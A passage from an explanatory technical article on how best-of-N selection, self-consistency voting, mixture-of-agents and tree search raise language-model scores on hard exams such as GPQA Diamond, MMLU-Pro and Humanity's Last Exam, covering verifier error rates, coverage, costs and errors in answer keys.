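# Best-of-N, self-consistency, mixture-of-agents and tree search on expert-level exam questions

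## What are the hard exams, and what does it mean to spend more compute on a question?

Inference compute is the computation a language model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. A user can increase it by letting the model reason for longer or by having it answer the same question several times. The second approach requires a way to turn several answers into one. Best-of-N selection scores the answers and keeps the best. Self-consistency picks the most common answer. Mixture-of-agents gives the answers to another model call, which writes a new one. Monte Carlo tree search works on partial answers and devotes most of the compute to those that look promising.

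Researchers measure how much extra compute helps by using exams with a fixed answer key. The exams have to be hard, because a model that answers correctly on the first attempt gains nothing from a second. GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) are three that researchers often use. They differ considerably in how easy it is to guess the right answer, which affects the methods' results.

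### The three exams

In 2023, David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues released GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), a set of 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. People who have or are working towards a PhD in the relevant field answer about 65% correctly, according to Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation of a public library of exam code. Skilled and motivated people from other fields answer 34% correctly, according to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024). GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that Epoch AI, a research group that runs the exam on new models, describes as higher-quality and challenging.

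Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. In one example from Inspect Evals, two quantum states have lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the candidate must pick the energy difference at which an observer could tell them apart. The energy of the shorter-lived state is uncertain by roughly 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and only one option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger than that. Someone who knows the uncertainty principle can work this out in one line, but someone who doesn't will struggle even to find the right page to read.

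MMLU-Pro is broader and much larger. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, started from an older exam, MMLU, on which the leading models all scored 86 to 87%. They ran eight small models on it and removed the 5,886 of 13,937 questions that more than four of the models got right. They then added science and engineering problems from a teaching website and two university-level collections, and used GPT-4-Turbo to write extra wrong options, raising the usual number of options from four to ten. Human experts checked the results and removed "wrong" options that were in fact right. The final exam has 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines, from mathematics and physics to law, history and psychology. About 83% of the questions have ten options and the average is 9.47, so random guessing scores about 11%.

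In MMLU-Pro, all the law, history, philosophy and health questions come from the old MMLU, while 93% of the engineering questions come from the teaching website and need long calculations. A difference between law and engineering results is therefore partly due to the type of question.

The organisers of HLE, the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, collected new questions instead of filtering old ones. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025), nearly 1,000 contributors from over 500 institutions wrote them, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. A $500,000 prize pool encouraged submissions. The organisers first tested every question on the best models of the day. A free-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one got it right. More than 70,000 attempts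 produced about 13,000 questions that passed, and two rounds of human review cut those to the 2,500 in the public exam.

Mathematics makes up 41% of HLE. Biology and medicine account for 11%, computer science and AI for 10%, physics for 9%, the humanities and social sciences together for 9%, chemistry for 7%, and engineering for 4%. Other subjects make up the rest. About 14% of the questions include an image. Multiple-choice questions make up 24% of the exam and have five or more options each, so random guessing would score less than 5% on the whole exam. The other questions require a short exact answer, such as the number of paired tendons that a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

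Free-form answers are harder to grade than multiple-choice letters. On MMLU-Pro, a short program looks for the phrase "answer is" followed by a letter, and picks an option at random if it finds none. Matching text this way would fail on HLE, where 0.5 and 1/2 are the same answer. Phan and colleagues instead use a second model, o3-mini, as a judge. It extracts the final answer and compares it with the key, allowing a small numerical margin, and is instructed not to attempt the problem itself. Voting among free-form answers poses the same difficulty, because it also requires deciding which answers count as equal.

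Answers are graded as either right or wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out that HLE's main score gives no credit for "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing.

The first scores on HLE were low (2.7% for GPT-4o, 8.0% for OpenAI's o1), partly because the organisers had removed questions that models could answer. Phan and colleagues explain that the scores were above zero because models are noisy, and a model that fails a question once sometimes gets it right on another attempt. All four methods rely on that noise. How much of it is luck depends on the number of answer options. Eight blind guesses would include the right answer on 90% of four-option questions, 57% of ten-option questions, and almost no free-answer mathematics questions.

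### Where the best models stand

GPQA Diamond is nearly exhausted. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a leaderboard that an independent testing company maintains, has OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in first place at 96.3%, with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%. The leader misses about seven questions out of 198. (The 65% for human experts refers to the full set of 448, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable.)

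GPT-4o led MMLU-Pro in 2024 with 72.6%. The best available figure for more recent models is less reliable. It comes from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page on the benchmark-tracking site Codesota, which lists the top models at about 91%. The page's top score for GPQA Diamond, about 85%, is out of date, so its MMLU-Pro figure may be too.

The most useful current HLE scores are on HLE-Diamond, a corrected subset of 1,000 questions that the organisers launched in September 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%. The Chinese models Qwen4-Max and MiniMax M4 score about 44%.

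A technique that added ten points to a 2024 model's score on GPQA Diamond cannot add ten points to a model that already scores 96%. Small gains are also hard to distinguish from chance. For a model that gets half the questions right, the standard error of the score (the typical error due to which questions happened to be drawn) is about 3.6 points on GPQA Diamond, 1 point on the whole of HLE and half a point on MMLU-Pro. On a sample of 100 questions it is 5 points. Comparing two methods on the same questions can be more precise because they share some of this luck, but a lead of two or three questions out of 100 is still very weak evidence that one method is better.

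### Errors in the answer key

HLE's reviewers did not have to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. Some wrong answer keys passed review, and how many is disputed.

In July 2025 Michael Skarlinski, Jon Laurent and colleagues at FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, estimated that around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. Phan and colleagues had audited the exam twice before releasing it. In each audit, experts reviewed a sample of 200 questions and the original writers could reply, and the exam was revised between the two rounds. They found a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set. At FutureHouse's suggestion, they also had experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found a rate of about 18%. Much of the gap with FutureHouse's estimate comes from how disagreement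 is counted. When a single dissenting expert could flag a question, the 18% rose to 25%. Phan and colleagues argue for using several reviewers because in some cases only one knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. Their argument is fair, but even their lower estimates are large.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, repaired and certified 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Not all of the 1,143 had wrong answer keys, because the recorded faults also included unclear questions and bad worked solutions. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam than on the original, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items whose question or answer had been wrong.

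There is some reason to be cautious about the size of that gain. The team works at Alibaba, partly in the group that builds the Qwen models, and it used eight attempts by several leading models to find questions where their answers differed sharply from the answer key. This method is more likely to catch errors that lower models' scores than errors that raise them. But human experts made the final decisions, and the direction of the result matches the other audits.

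GPQA Diamond's answer key seems to have fewer errors. If a model agrees with the key on 96% of the questions, few of the key's answers can be wrong, unless the model has memorised them.

Wrong keys lower everybody's score, and they also distort the effect of extra attempts. If a model usually finds the true answer but the key is wrong, more votes will make the model more likely to be marked wrong. And if an experimenter counts a question as solved whenever any of a hundred attempts matches the key, some attempts will match a wrong key by accident. On HLE, both effects should be strongest in chemistry and biology. The organisers have since announced HLE-Rolling, a version that they update as people report errors, but most published results on the four methods use the original exam.

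### From one attempt to several

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a score to every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. Temperature, written T, controls how random the draw is. The probability of token i is proportional to exp(sᵢ/T), where sᵢ is its score. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at T = 1, they have 69% and 31% at T = 0.5, and 55% and 45% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of drawing the highest-scoring token approaches 100%.

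A sample is one complete attempt at a question, drawn in this way. At temperature zero all samples are nearly identical, so repeated sampling needs a temperature above zero, different prompts or different models. Phan and colleagues ran their HLE tests at temperature zero where the model allowed it, which is sensible for measuring a single attempt but useless for measuring the effect of repeated sampling.

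Most samples contain a chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before its answer. In *Diverse Inference and Verification for Advanced Reasoning*, Drori, Longhitano and colleagues (2025) write the probability of a sample as p(z, y | x) = p(z | x) · p(y | z, x), where the model first draws a chain of thought z given the question x, then an answer y given both. Two samples can have the same answer but quite different chains of thought. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 53.5% on MMLU-Pro when it had to answer immediately and 72.6% with a chain of thought, while on the older MMLU the difference was only 1.5 points.

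A reasoning model is one trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought before answering. Reinforcement learning here means that the model tries many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Such a model already uses a lot of compute on each question, which complicates any comparison with older models.

The last component is a verifier, a model or program that scores an answer without seeing the answer key. An outcome reward model is trained to give one score to a whole solution, while a process reward model scores each step. Drori and colleagues distinguish perfect verifiers from imperfect ones. Lean, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs, is perfect in their sense because it rejects wrong proofs. No comparable verifier exists for a question about Hebrew syllables or hummingbird tendons. Verifiers for such questions accept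 some wrong answers, and these false positives limit accuracy however many samples one draws.

Oracle feedback means telling the model, or the selector, whether an answer matches the answer key. It can be useful in experiments, but nobody has the key in real use.

All four methods have a part that produces candidates and a part that turns them into one answer:

- Best-of-N draws N samples independently, has a verifier score each, and returns the one with the highest score.
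- Self-consistency draws N samples independently and returns the most frequent final answer.
- Mixture-of-agents collects answers from several proposer calls, to one model or to different ones, and an aggregator call reads them and writes the final answer.
- Monte Carlo tree search grows a tree of partial solutions, spends each new attempt on the branch whose past scores and few visits make it most promising, and returns an answer from the best branch.

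A method can fail at generating candidates or at choosing among them. If no candidate is right, neither a vote nor a verifier can return the right answer, though the aggregator in mixture-of-agents may, since it can write an answer that none of the proposers gave. If a candidate is right and the method returns a wrong one, the failure is in the choosing.

### Counting the cost

Papers report compute in at least five units: samples, tokens, arithmetic operations, running time and money. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared published tests that limited output tokens, turns or elapsed hours. They had to convert these limits to total tokens to plot the tests on one graph. For HLE, they put the usual budget at 64,000 tokens per attempt. They allowed 5 million, with repeated submissions,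 and scores kept rising well past the usual budget, so an HLE score is incomplete without the budget used to obtain it.

The choice of unit can also change the order of the methods. In an invented example, a question has 500 tokens, each attempt has 4,000 tokens, and each method makes eight attempts. An output token costs five times as much as an input token, which is in the usual range because a model can read many tokens at once but must write them one at a time. The verifier has the same token prices, reads the question and a whole attempt, and writes almost nothing. Mixture-of-agents uses seven proposers and one aggregator. Tree search makes one full attempt and then seven more, each restarting halfway through an earlier one.

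| Method | Tokens written | Tokens read | Price, in thousands of input tokens | Waiting time, in full attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 32,000 | 4,000 | 164 | 1 |
| Best-of-N | 32,000 | 40,000 | 200 | 1, plus scoring |
| Mixture-of-agents | 32,000 | 32,000 | 192 | 2 |
| Tree search | 18,000 | 54,000 | 144 | 4.5, plus scoring |

The four methods use the same number of attempts. Tree search costs the least money because it reuses partial work, but it takes by far the longest because each new attempt has to wait for the previous one's score. Eight independent samples can run in parallel and finish in about the time the slowest one takes, though this doesn't reduce the total computation. In mixture-of-agents, the aggregator has to wait for the proposers and then take all their outputs as input, which accounts for most of the extra input tokens.

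This order can easily change. Many commercial reasoning models hide their chain of thought and show only a short answer. If each answer is 300 tokens long, the aggregator reads 2,600 tokens instead of 28,500, and mixture-of-agents takes almost the same amount of compute as a vote. Hidden reasoning also makes tree search harder, since a user cannot restart a line of reasoning halfway without access to it. Using a small verifier saves compute in a way that token counts don't show. A model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter (one of the numbers that training sets) for each token, so a verifier with 7 billion parameters does a tenth of the work per token of one with 70 billion.

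Published token counts can leave out some of the compute used. McFadyen and colleagues count input, output and reasoning tokens for the model under test, but not the tokens of the judge that grades it. That is reasonable, because the judge is part of the exam. In best-of-N, however, the verifier is part of the method, so a comparison that omits its tokens understates the compute best-of-N uses, by 36,000 tokens per question in the example above.

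## When does best-of-N pick the right answer?

Best-of-N picks the right answer when at least one of the N samples is right and the verifier scores it above every wrong one. Drawing more samples makes a right answer more likely to appear, but it can also add wrong answers that the verifier scores higher.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues gave the method its standard form in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They trained a version of GPT-3 on grade-school maths problems and had it write 100 solutions to each training problem. They labelled each solution by whether its final answer matched the key, then trained a second copy of GPT-3 to predict that label. At test time, this verifier ranked 100 new solutions to each problem and the system returned the top one. This improved accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger. A large generator with a small verifier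 did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, so the team suggested that the verifier relied more on coarse clues than on checking the work.

### Scoring a solution, its steps, or a pair

Cobbe and colleagues' verifier is an outcome reward model, since it learns from one label per solution. The label is crude because a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning counts as right. This should happen far more often on a four-option exam, where a blind guess has a one-in-four chance of being correct.

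With a process reward model, the system also needs a rule for combining the step scores. Suppose solution A has step scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.90, and solution B has 0.70 on all four steps. Using the minimum score selects B (0.70 to 0.30), while using the last score (0.90 to 0.70) or the average (0.76 to 0.70) selects A.

Which rule makes sense for combining step scores depends on what the scores measure. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, point out that some process reward models judge whether a step is correct, while others predict the chance that the solution will reach the right answer. If the scores measure correctness, taking the minimum makes sense because one wrong step can ruin a derivation. Using the last score makes sense for predictions of the outcome, since it already takes the earlier steps into account. The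 average is harder to defend because high scores on many trivial steps can hide one fatal error in a long solution.

A general language model can also be the verifier, and it is often the same model that wrote the answers. The system can prompt the verifier several times to assess whether a solution is right, then average the verdicts. In pairwise comparison, the verifier instead picks the better of two solutions, and a knockout tournament repeats this until one solution remains.

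Liu and colleagues found that verifiers that write a critique typically beat those that output only a number when both use the same underlying model. Step scores often beat whole-solution scores for choosing among multi-step solutions. They also found that many reward models, especially the number-only ones, become less reliable on subjects and difficulty levels unlike their training data. This is a concern for exams that cover subjects as different as quantum physics and law.

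### Coverage, and why it flatters multiple choice

If each of N independent samples is right with probability p, all of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N. Coverage, the chance that at least one is right, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N. A model that solves a question 5% of the time has 34% coverage with eight samples and 96% with 64.

Drawing more samples can raise coverage much more than it improves the selection of answers. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 128 competition problems from MATH. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. They also selected answers by majority vote, by highest reward-model score, and by a vote weighted by those scores. The largest improvement in accuracy among these methods over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

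The formula applies to one question at a time, and using an exam's average success rate in it gives far too high an estimate of coverage. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed Brown and colleagues' samples. The model's success rate averaged 27% across problems, which would give 96% coverage at ten tries if all problems were equally hard. Actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

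Right answers in this kind of test mostly come from valid reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that had reached the right answer to grade-school math problems, and over 90% were valid, even on problems that the model rarely solved. A lucky guess is unlikely when the answer can be any number.

On multiple-choice questions, guessing alone can produce high coverage. Blind guessing among four options reaches 90% coverage in eight tries (1 − 0.75⁸) and 99% in sixteen. Even with ten options, 32 guesses cover 97%. A model that can solve 60% of the questions on a four-option exam and guesses blindly on the rest scores 70% with one attempt and reaches 96% coverage with eight. All 26 extra points come from guessing. A verifier could turn them into a higher score only if it could identify the correct answers to questions the model can't solve, in which case it could answer those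 questions itself.

### What the verifier's mistakes cost

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the system returns one of the accepted answers at random. If the model is right 20% of the time, then out of 100 samples the verifier accepts 18 right answers and 24 wrong ones. The returned answer is right 18/42 = 43% of the time. If the model is right only 2% of the time, then out of 1,000 samples the verifier accepts 18 right answers and 294 wrong ones, and the returned answer is right 6% of the time.

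Drawing more samples doesn't change these percentages. It only raises the chance that the verifier accepts something. Let a be the probability that a sample is right and accepted, and b the probability that it is wrong and accepted. Iyengar proves that the chance of returning a right answer is

a/(a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)^N].

The second factor goes to 1 as N grows, which leaves a/(a + b) as a ceiling. For the invented verifier above:

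| Samples | Coverage at p = 20% | Right answer returned | Coverage at p = 2% | Right answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 2% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 59% | 38% | 8% | 4.5% |
| 8 | 83% | 42% | 15% | 5.5% |
| 64 | 100% | 43% | 73% | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 43% | 100% | 5.8% |

(With one sample the method does slightly worse than having no verifier, because the formula counts a question as failed if the verifier rejects everything.)

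Hard questions need better verifiers because fewer of the sampled answers are right. If a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the odds that an accepted answer is right are 0.9/0.3 = 3 times the odds for a sampled answer. When 20% of sampled answers are right, the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4. When only 2% are right, they rise from 1:49 to 3:49, which is still only about a 6% chance of being right. For the returned answer to be right half the time, the ratio of acceptance rates must be 4 on the easier question and 49 on the harder one. A verifier that still accepts 90% of right answers can therefore accept at most 22.5% of wrong answers on the easier question and 1.8% on the harder one.

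Most real verifiers fall well short of 49. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight language-model judges on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) measured how well Gemini 1.5 Pro checks its own maths with a careful prompt, and tested other models on hard cases left over from its experiments. *Trust but Verify* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro check GPT-5.5's answers to 513 HLE questions. Of these questions, 52% ended up in a high-confidence group, where 59% of the answers were right, compared with 31% in the rest. These figures imply the acceptance rates in the last row.

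| Verifier | Test | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of eight judges, at random (Iyengar) | MATH-500 | 93% | 51% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Zhao and colleagues) | Hardest MATH problems | 86% | 17% | 5.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Zhao and colleagues) | AIME 2023 | 93% | 7% | 13 |
| GPT-4o (Zhao and colleagues) | Leftover hard cases | 77% | 69% | 1.1 |
| o1-preview (Zhao and colleagues) | Leftover hard cases | 100% | 31% | 3.2 |
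| Gemini 3.1 Pro (*Trust but Verify*) | HLE | 67% | 39% | 1.7 |

The rows aren't a fair ranking of the models. The two Gemini 1.5 Pro rows combine 20 checks per answer, and the one for AIME (a competition for strong American high-school students) is based on only six questions. The leftover cases had already caused trouble, so they make every model look bad. Errors in HLE's answer key probably lower the last ratio somewhat, but a ratio of 1.7 between two strong 2026 models is still low. It would raise the solver's accuracy on a question from 2% to about 3%.

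*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measures how much verifier errors hurt best-of-N by randomly flipping a perfect verifier's verdicts. A small model wrote 32 solutions to each of 512 grade-school problems, and 20.9% of its solutions were right. Best-of-32 scored 77.2% with the perfect verifier, 53.1% with 10% of verdicts flipped, and 28.7% with 30% flipped. A plain majority vote scored 45.5%, which is better than best-of-32 with 30% of verdicts flipped. If every problem had the same 20.9% success rate, the formula would give about 70% at a 10% error rate. The actual score was lower because many problems are much harder than that average, and on those, wrongly accepted solutions outnumber correct ones.

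### Weak models, strong models and convincing mistakes

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) asked whether a weak model with unlimited attempts could match a strong model's single attempt. They used programming tasks, with a small set of tests as the verifier and a much larger set to check whether a program was correct. Programs the verifier accepted were more likely to be wrong when they came from weaker models than from stronger ones. Even with unlimited attempts, several models could not reach GPT-4o's score on one attempt.

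When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that test, even with free compute. Models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. GPQA, MMLU-Pro and HLE don't deduct from the main score for wrong answers, so under this rule their scores would level off at the ceiling rather than fall.

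Iyengar's results on similar tasks seem to show the opposite. The tests accepted only 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible because Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that are accepted, while the other finding concerns the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Suppose the weak model writes a correct program 10% of the time, the strong one does so 90% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program. At Iyengar's acceptance rates, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, but only 3% of the strong model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs.

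So a verifier's accuracy on one model's answers may not hold for a better model's. For reward models, setting a separate threshold for each answering model partly fixes this. Iyengar found that 16 of 19 reward models passed a larger Llama model's wrong answers more often than a smaller one's at a fixed threshold, but the difference disappeared after he reset the threshold for each.

### When the highest score is a bad sign

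Best-of-N usually picks the answer the verifier scores highest, rather than a random one from those it accepts. This can work much better if nearly all the top scores go to right answers, but it can also do much worse, because picking the highest of many scores tends to select wrong answers that the verifier overrates.

An invented example shows both. A model gives a right answer 20% of the time, and the verifier scores those answers 0.9. One sample in 200 is a wrong answer with some feature that makes the verifier score it 0.99, and all other wrong answers score 0.5. Best-of-N succeeds if the samples include a right answer and no wrong answer that scores 0.99, which has probability 0.995^N − 0.795^N. That is 20% for one sample, 80% for eight and about 90% for sixteen, but it falls to 61% for 100 and 13% for 400. Coverage is at least 97% from sixteen samples on.

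In Cobbe and colleagues' original experiment, accuracy with a 6-billion-parameter verifier rose up to 400 samples and then dropped, which they attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. They also tried taking a vote among the top-ranked solutions, which makes it harder for one overrated solution to win.

According to Iyengar's formula for top-score selection, as N grows, accuracy approaches the share of right answers among the samples with the very highest scores, whatever the verifier's average accuracy. That share can vary a great deal between exams, so a selector that does very well on maths can be a poor choice for expert science. Iyengar used answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and a published score that combines many judges and reward models. On MATH-500, choosing the top score gave 86–93%, against about 81% for choosing among answers that the judges accepted. On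 GPQA, the top score gave only about 43%, while a single judge's verdict gave 46–49%.

### Checking each answer many times

One response to a weak verifier is to run it more often. Zhao and colleagues, who took this further than most, had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 answers to each question, then check each answer up to 50 times by rewriting it as a formal proof and looking for errors. When the top three answers had nearly equal scores and disagreed, the model compared each pair 100 times.

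| Test | One attempt | Vote over 200 | Self-checking over 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1/15 | 4/15 | 8/15 |
| MATH | 426/500 | 460/500 | 467/500 |
| LiveBench Math | 104/200 | 118/200 | 135/200 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 63/140 | 75/140 | 97/140 |

On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 samples gave the answer 1, and only one gave the right answer, 601. The vote returned 1. Self-checking gave the right answer a score of 0.98 and the most common answer 0.36.

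They also found that, among questions with at least one right candidate, accuracy rose as they added candidates, even with the number of checks per answer held fixed. This seems to contradict the previous section. Their explanation is that a larger pool is more likely to contain a right answer that is also well argued, and good arguments are easier to verify. So on these tests, the highest scores went to good solutions more often than to deceptive ones. Each result comes from a single run, and none of the tests is an expert-level exam like GPQA or HLE.

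The full procedure would generate about 130 million tokens per AIME question and cost $650 at the prices of the time. Discarding weak candidates early cut that to about $200, and using the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash as the checker cut it to $12. With Flash checking Pro's answers, the system still answered 7 of the 15 AIME questions correctly, but on MATH it scored 456, slightly below the vote.

Repeated checks help only if the errors differ from one check to the next. Iyengar compared a single judge's verdict with the majority of nine verdicts, each from a judge drawn at random from a pool of eight. On GPQA, the majority accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones, and accuracy rose by 1.2 points with 4 samples, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. On MATH-500, accuracy barely changed, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and further checks repeated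 the mistake. Extra checks lower the highest accuracy best-of-N can reach whenever they raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones.

He also warns against assuming that a judge is equally accurate on every question. A forecast based on average error rates predicted that the extra GPQA checks would add 10.0 points with 64 samples, about twice the actual gain.

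### Tournaments

Zhao and colleagues' system relied heavily on pairwise comparison. Without comparisons to break ties, it scored 457 on MATH, below the 460 achieved by voting. Comparing two solutions helps because the points where they disagree show the judge where to look for an error.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, built a whole selection method out of comparisons and proved guarantees for it. In the knockout version, the model writes N solutions and the system pairs them at random. The model compares each pair K times, and the solution that wins more of the comparisons goes through to the next round. The proof needs two assumptions about the question: the model sometimes produces a right solution (probability p > 0), and in any match between a right and a wrong solution it picks the right one more than half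 the time (probability c > 0.5). The probability of a wrong final answer is then at most

(1 − p)^N + ⌈log₂N⌉ · e^(−2K(c − 0.5)²).

The first term is the chance that all candidates are wrong. The second covers the chance that a right candidate loses in one of the log₂N rounds (rounded up). With p = 0.2, c = 0.7, 32 candidates and 50 comparisons per match, the bound is about 9%, and the procedure requires 1,582 model calls. Most of the paper's experiments used four comparisons per match, which puts the bound above 100% and makes it uninformative.

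A second theorem covers that case. If a share p of the candidates in one round are right, the winner of a random match is right when both candidates are right (probability p²), or when exactly one is (probability 2p(1 − p)) and that one wins (probability q). The share in the next round is therefore p² + 2p(1 − p)q. With q = 0.7, a starting share of 20% becomes 43% after three rounds (8 candidates) and 72% after six (64 candidates). A starting share of 2% becomes 14% after six rounds.

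Unlike the accept-or-reject verifier, this method has no ceiling, because every round tests the surviving answers again. But this holds only if no wrong answer systematically beats a right one, and that assumption often fails. On Zhao and colleagues' leftover hard cases, GPT-4o picked the right solution from a pair 43.2% of the time, below the 50% expected from chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed 56.1% and o1-preview 84.5%.

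Chen and colleagues' league version tolerates some of these errors. It compares each candidate with several random opponents and picks the candidate with the highest win rate, so a right solution can lose to a particular wrong one and still be chosen. The guarantee requires only that some right solutions have a higher average win rate than every wrong one, though a single unusually persuasive wrong answer can violate this condition.

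The knockout raised the accuracy of a mixture of Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on GPQA from 45% to 55% with 64 candidates. The league raised it from 45% to 53% with 16 candidates. On GPQA Diamond, the knockout raised the accuracy of QwQ-32B, an early reasoning model, from 60% to 72% with 16 candidates. The knockout beat voting over the same number of candidates for every model except Llama.

The knockout tournament needs extra calls to compare candidates, but it still did better than voting when those calls were counted. For the mixture, a knockout among 8 candidates (36 calls) beat a vote over 64, and for QwQ-32B, a knockout among 4 (10 calls) beat a vote over 16. Counting calls slightly understates the tournament's compute, because each comparison has to process two full solutions. The team gave no error bars, saying the repeat runs would cost too much.

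To check whether their theory explained the results, Chen and colleagues looked at questions where the model seemed to meet both assumptions and was not already right every time. Accuracy on these questions rose from 55% to 80%. On MMLU-Pro, with 100 questions per subject, all three setups improved steadily in engineering, but only Llama scaled well in philosophy. The researchers suggest that comparing two derivations can expose an error, while comparing two claims doesn't help a model that lacks the relevant fact.

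### Choosing without a trained verifier in 2026

Recent work has looked for signals that take less compute. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score*, replace the judge with a small embedding model. It turns each final answer into a vector uᵢ of length 1, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. The method computes a weighted average c = Σ pᵢuᵢ and returns the answer closest to c. The weights pᵢ can be equal, or can reflect how often an answer appears or the probability the generating model gave it. This helps when several samples express the same right answer in different words, because an exact-match vote would count them separately.

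The gains on GPQA Diamond, treated as a short-answer test, are small. With Qwen2.5-3B, a single attempt scored 20.9%, voting 21.4% and the best version of the new method 24.2%. With Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 23.0%, 17.4% and 26.2%. Choosing the best version after seeing the scores slightly overstates the new method's accuracy. A perfect selector would have scored 51.0% with Qwen and 52.5% with Llama on the same samples, so the method missed most of the available improvement. When the answers are already letters or numbers, there is little wording to reconcile, so the method behaves much like a vote.

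*FUSE* (2026) combines several imperfect verifiers without using any labelled answers. In its HLE test, seven verifiers choose among 50 Gemini 3 Pro answers to each of 649 text-only questions that the model answered correctly at least once. Leaving out the questions the model never solved isolates the selection problem, but it also makes scores higher than they would be on the full exam.

*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) compares the methods especially cleanly. Every method receives the same four samples, so none can win through luckier draws, and the verifier isn't given the vote counts. Requiring a stronger verifier is demanding, since the strongest model available has no stronger model to check it. Zhao and colleagues did beat voting with a model that checked its own work, but they used up to 50 checks per answer.

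## When does voting help, and when does it make things worse?

Self-consistency needs no verifier. The system extracts the final answer from each of the N samples and returns the most common one. It ignores the chains of thought when counting, so two samples that reach the same answer by different reasoning count as two votes.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, expecting correct reasoning to converge on one answer and mistakes to scatter. With 40 samples per question, Google's PaLM-540B rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. On harder multiple-choice school science questions it rose less, from 85.2% to 88.7%. UL2-20B, a much weaker model, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. Both models are long out of date, but people still use the method in almost the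 same form.

### Which answers count as the same?

A program has to find each final answer and decide which ones match before it can count votes. In the original maths experiments, the program looked for the phrase "The answer is" and took the first number after it. Option letters are the easiest to compare because two answers match only when the letters are the same.

Votes are harder to count when the answers are formulas. If five samples end in √2/2, 1/√2, 0.7071, 1/2 and 1/2, the first three agree, but a program that compares text will return 1/2 with two votes. Algebra software can merge the first two, and a numerical tolerance can add the third. For free text, a judge model usually has to compare the answers, as on HLE, and it can be wrong. The embedding method of Nguyen and colleagues avoids exact matching, and its simplest version beat ordinary voting by a statistically significant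 margin in 15 of 25 model-exam pairs.

In the same study, Llama-3.2-3B did much worse with voting on a formal-logic exam with four options per question. It scored 34.9% with one attempt at temperature zero but only 16.1% with a vote, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Either the model strongly favoured certain wrong options or the answer-extraction step lost many of the votes.

### The most probable answer wins

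As N grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives that answer, so the vote converges on the model's most probable answer. With enough votes, the result is almost always right if that answer is correct, even when most samples are wrong, and almost always wrong if it isn't.

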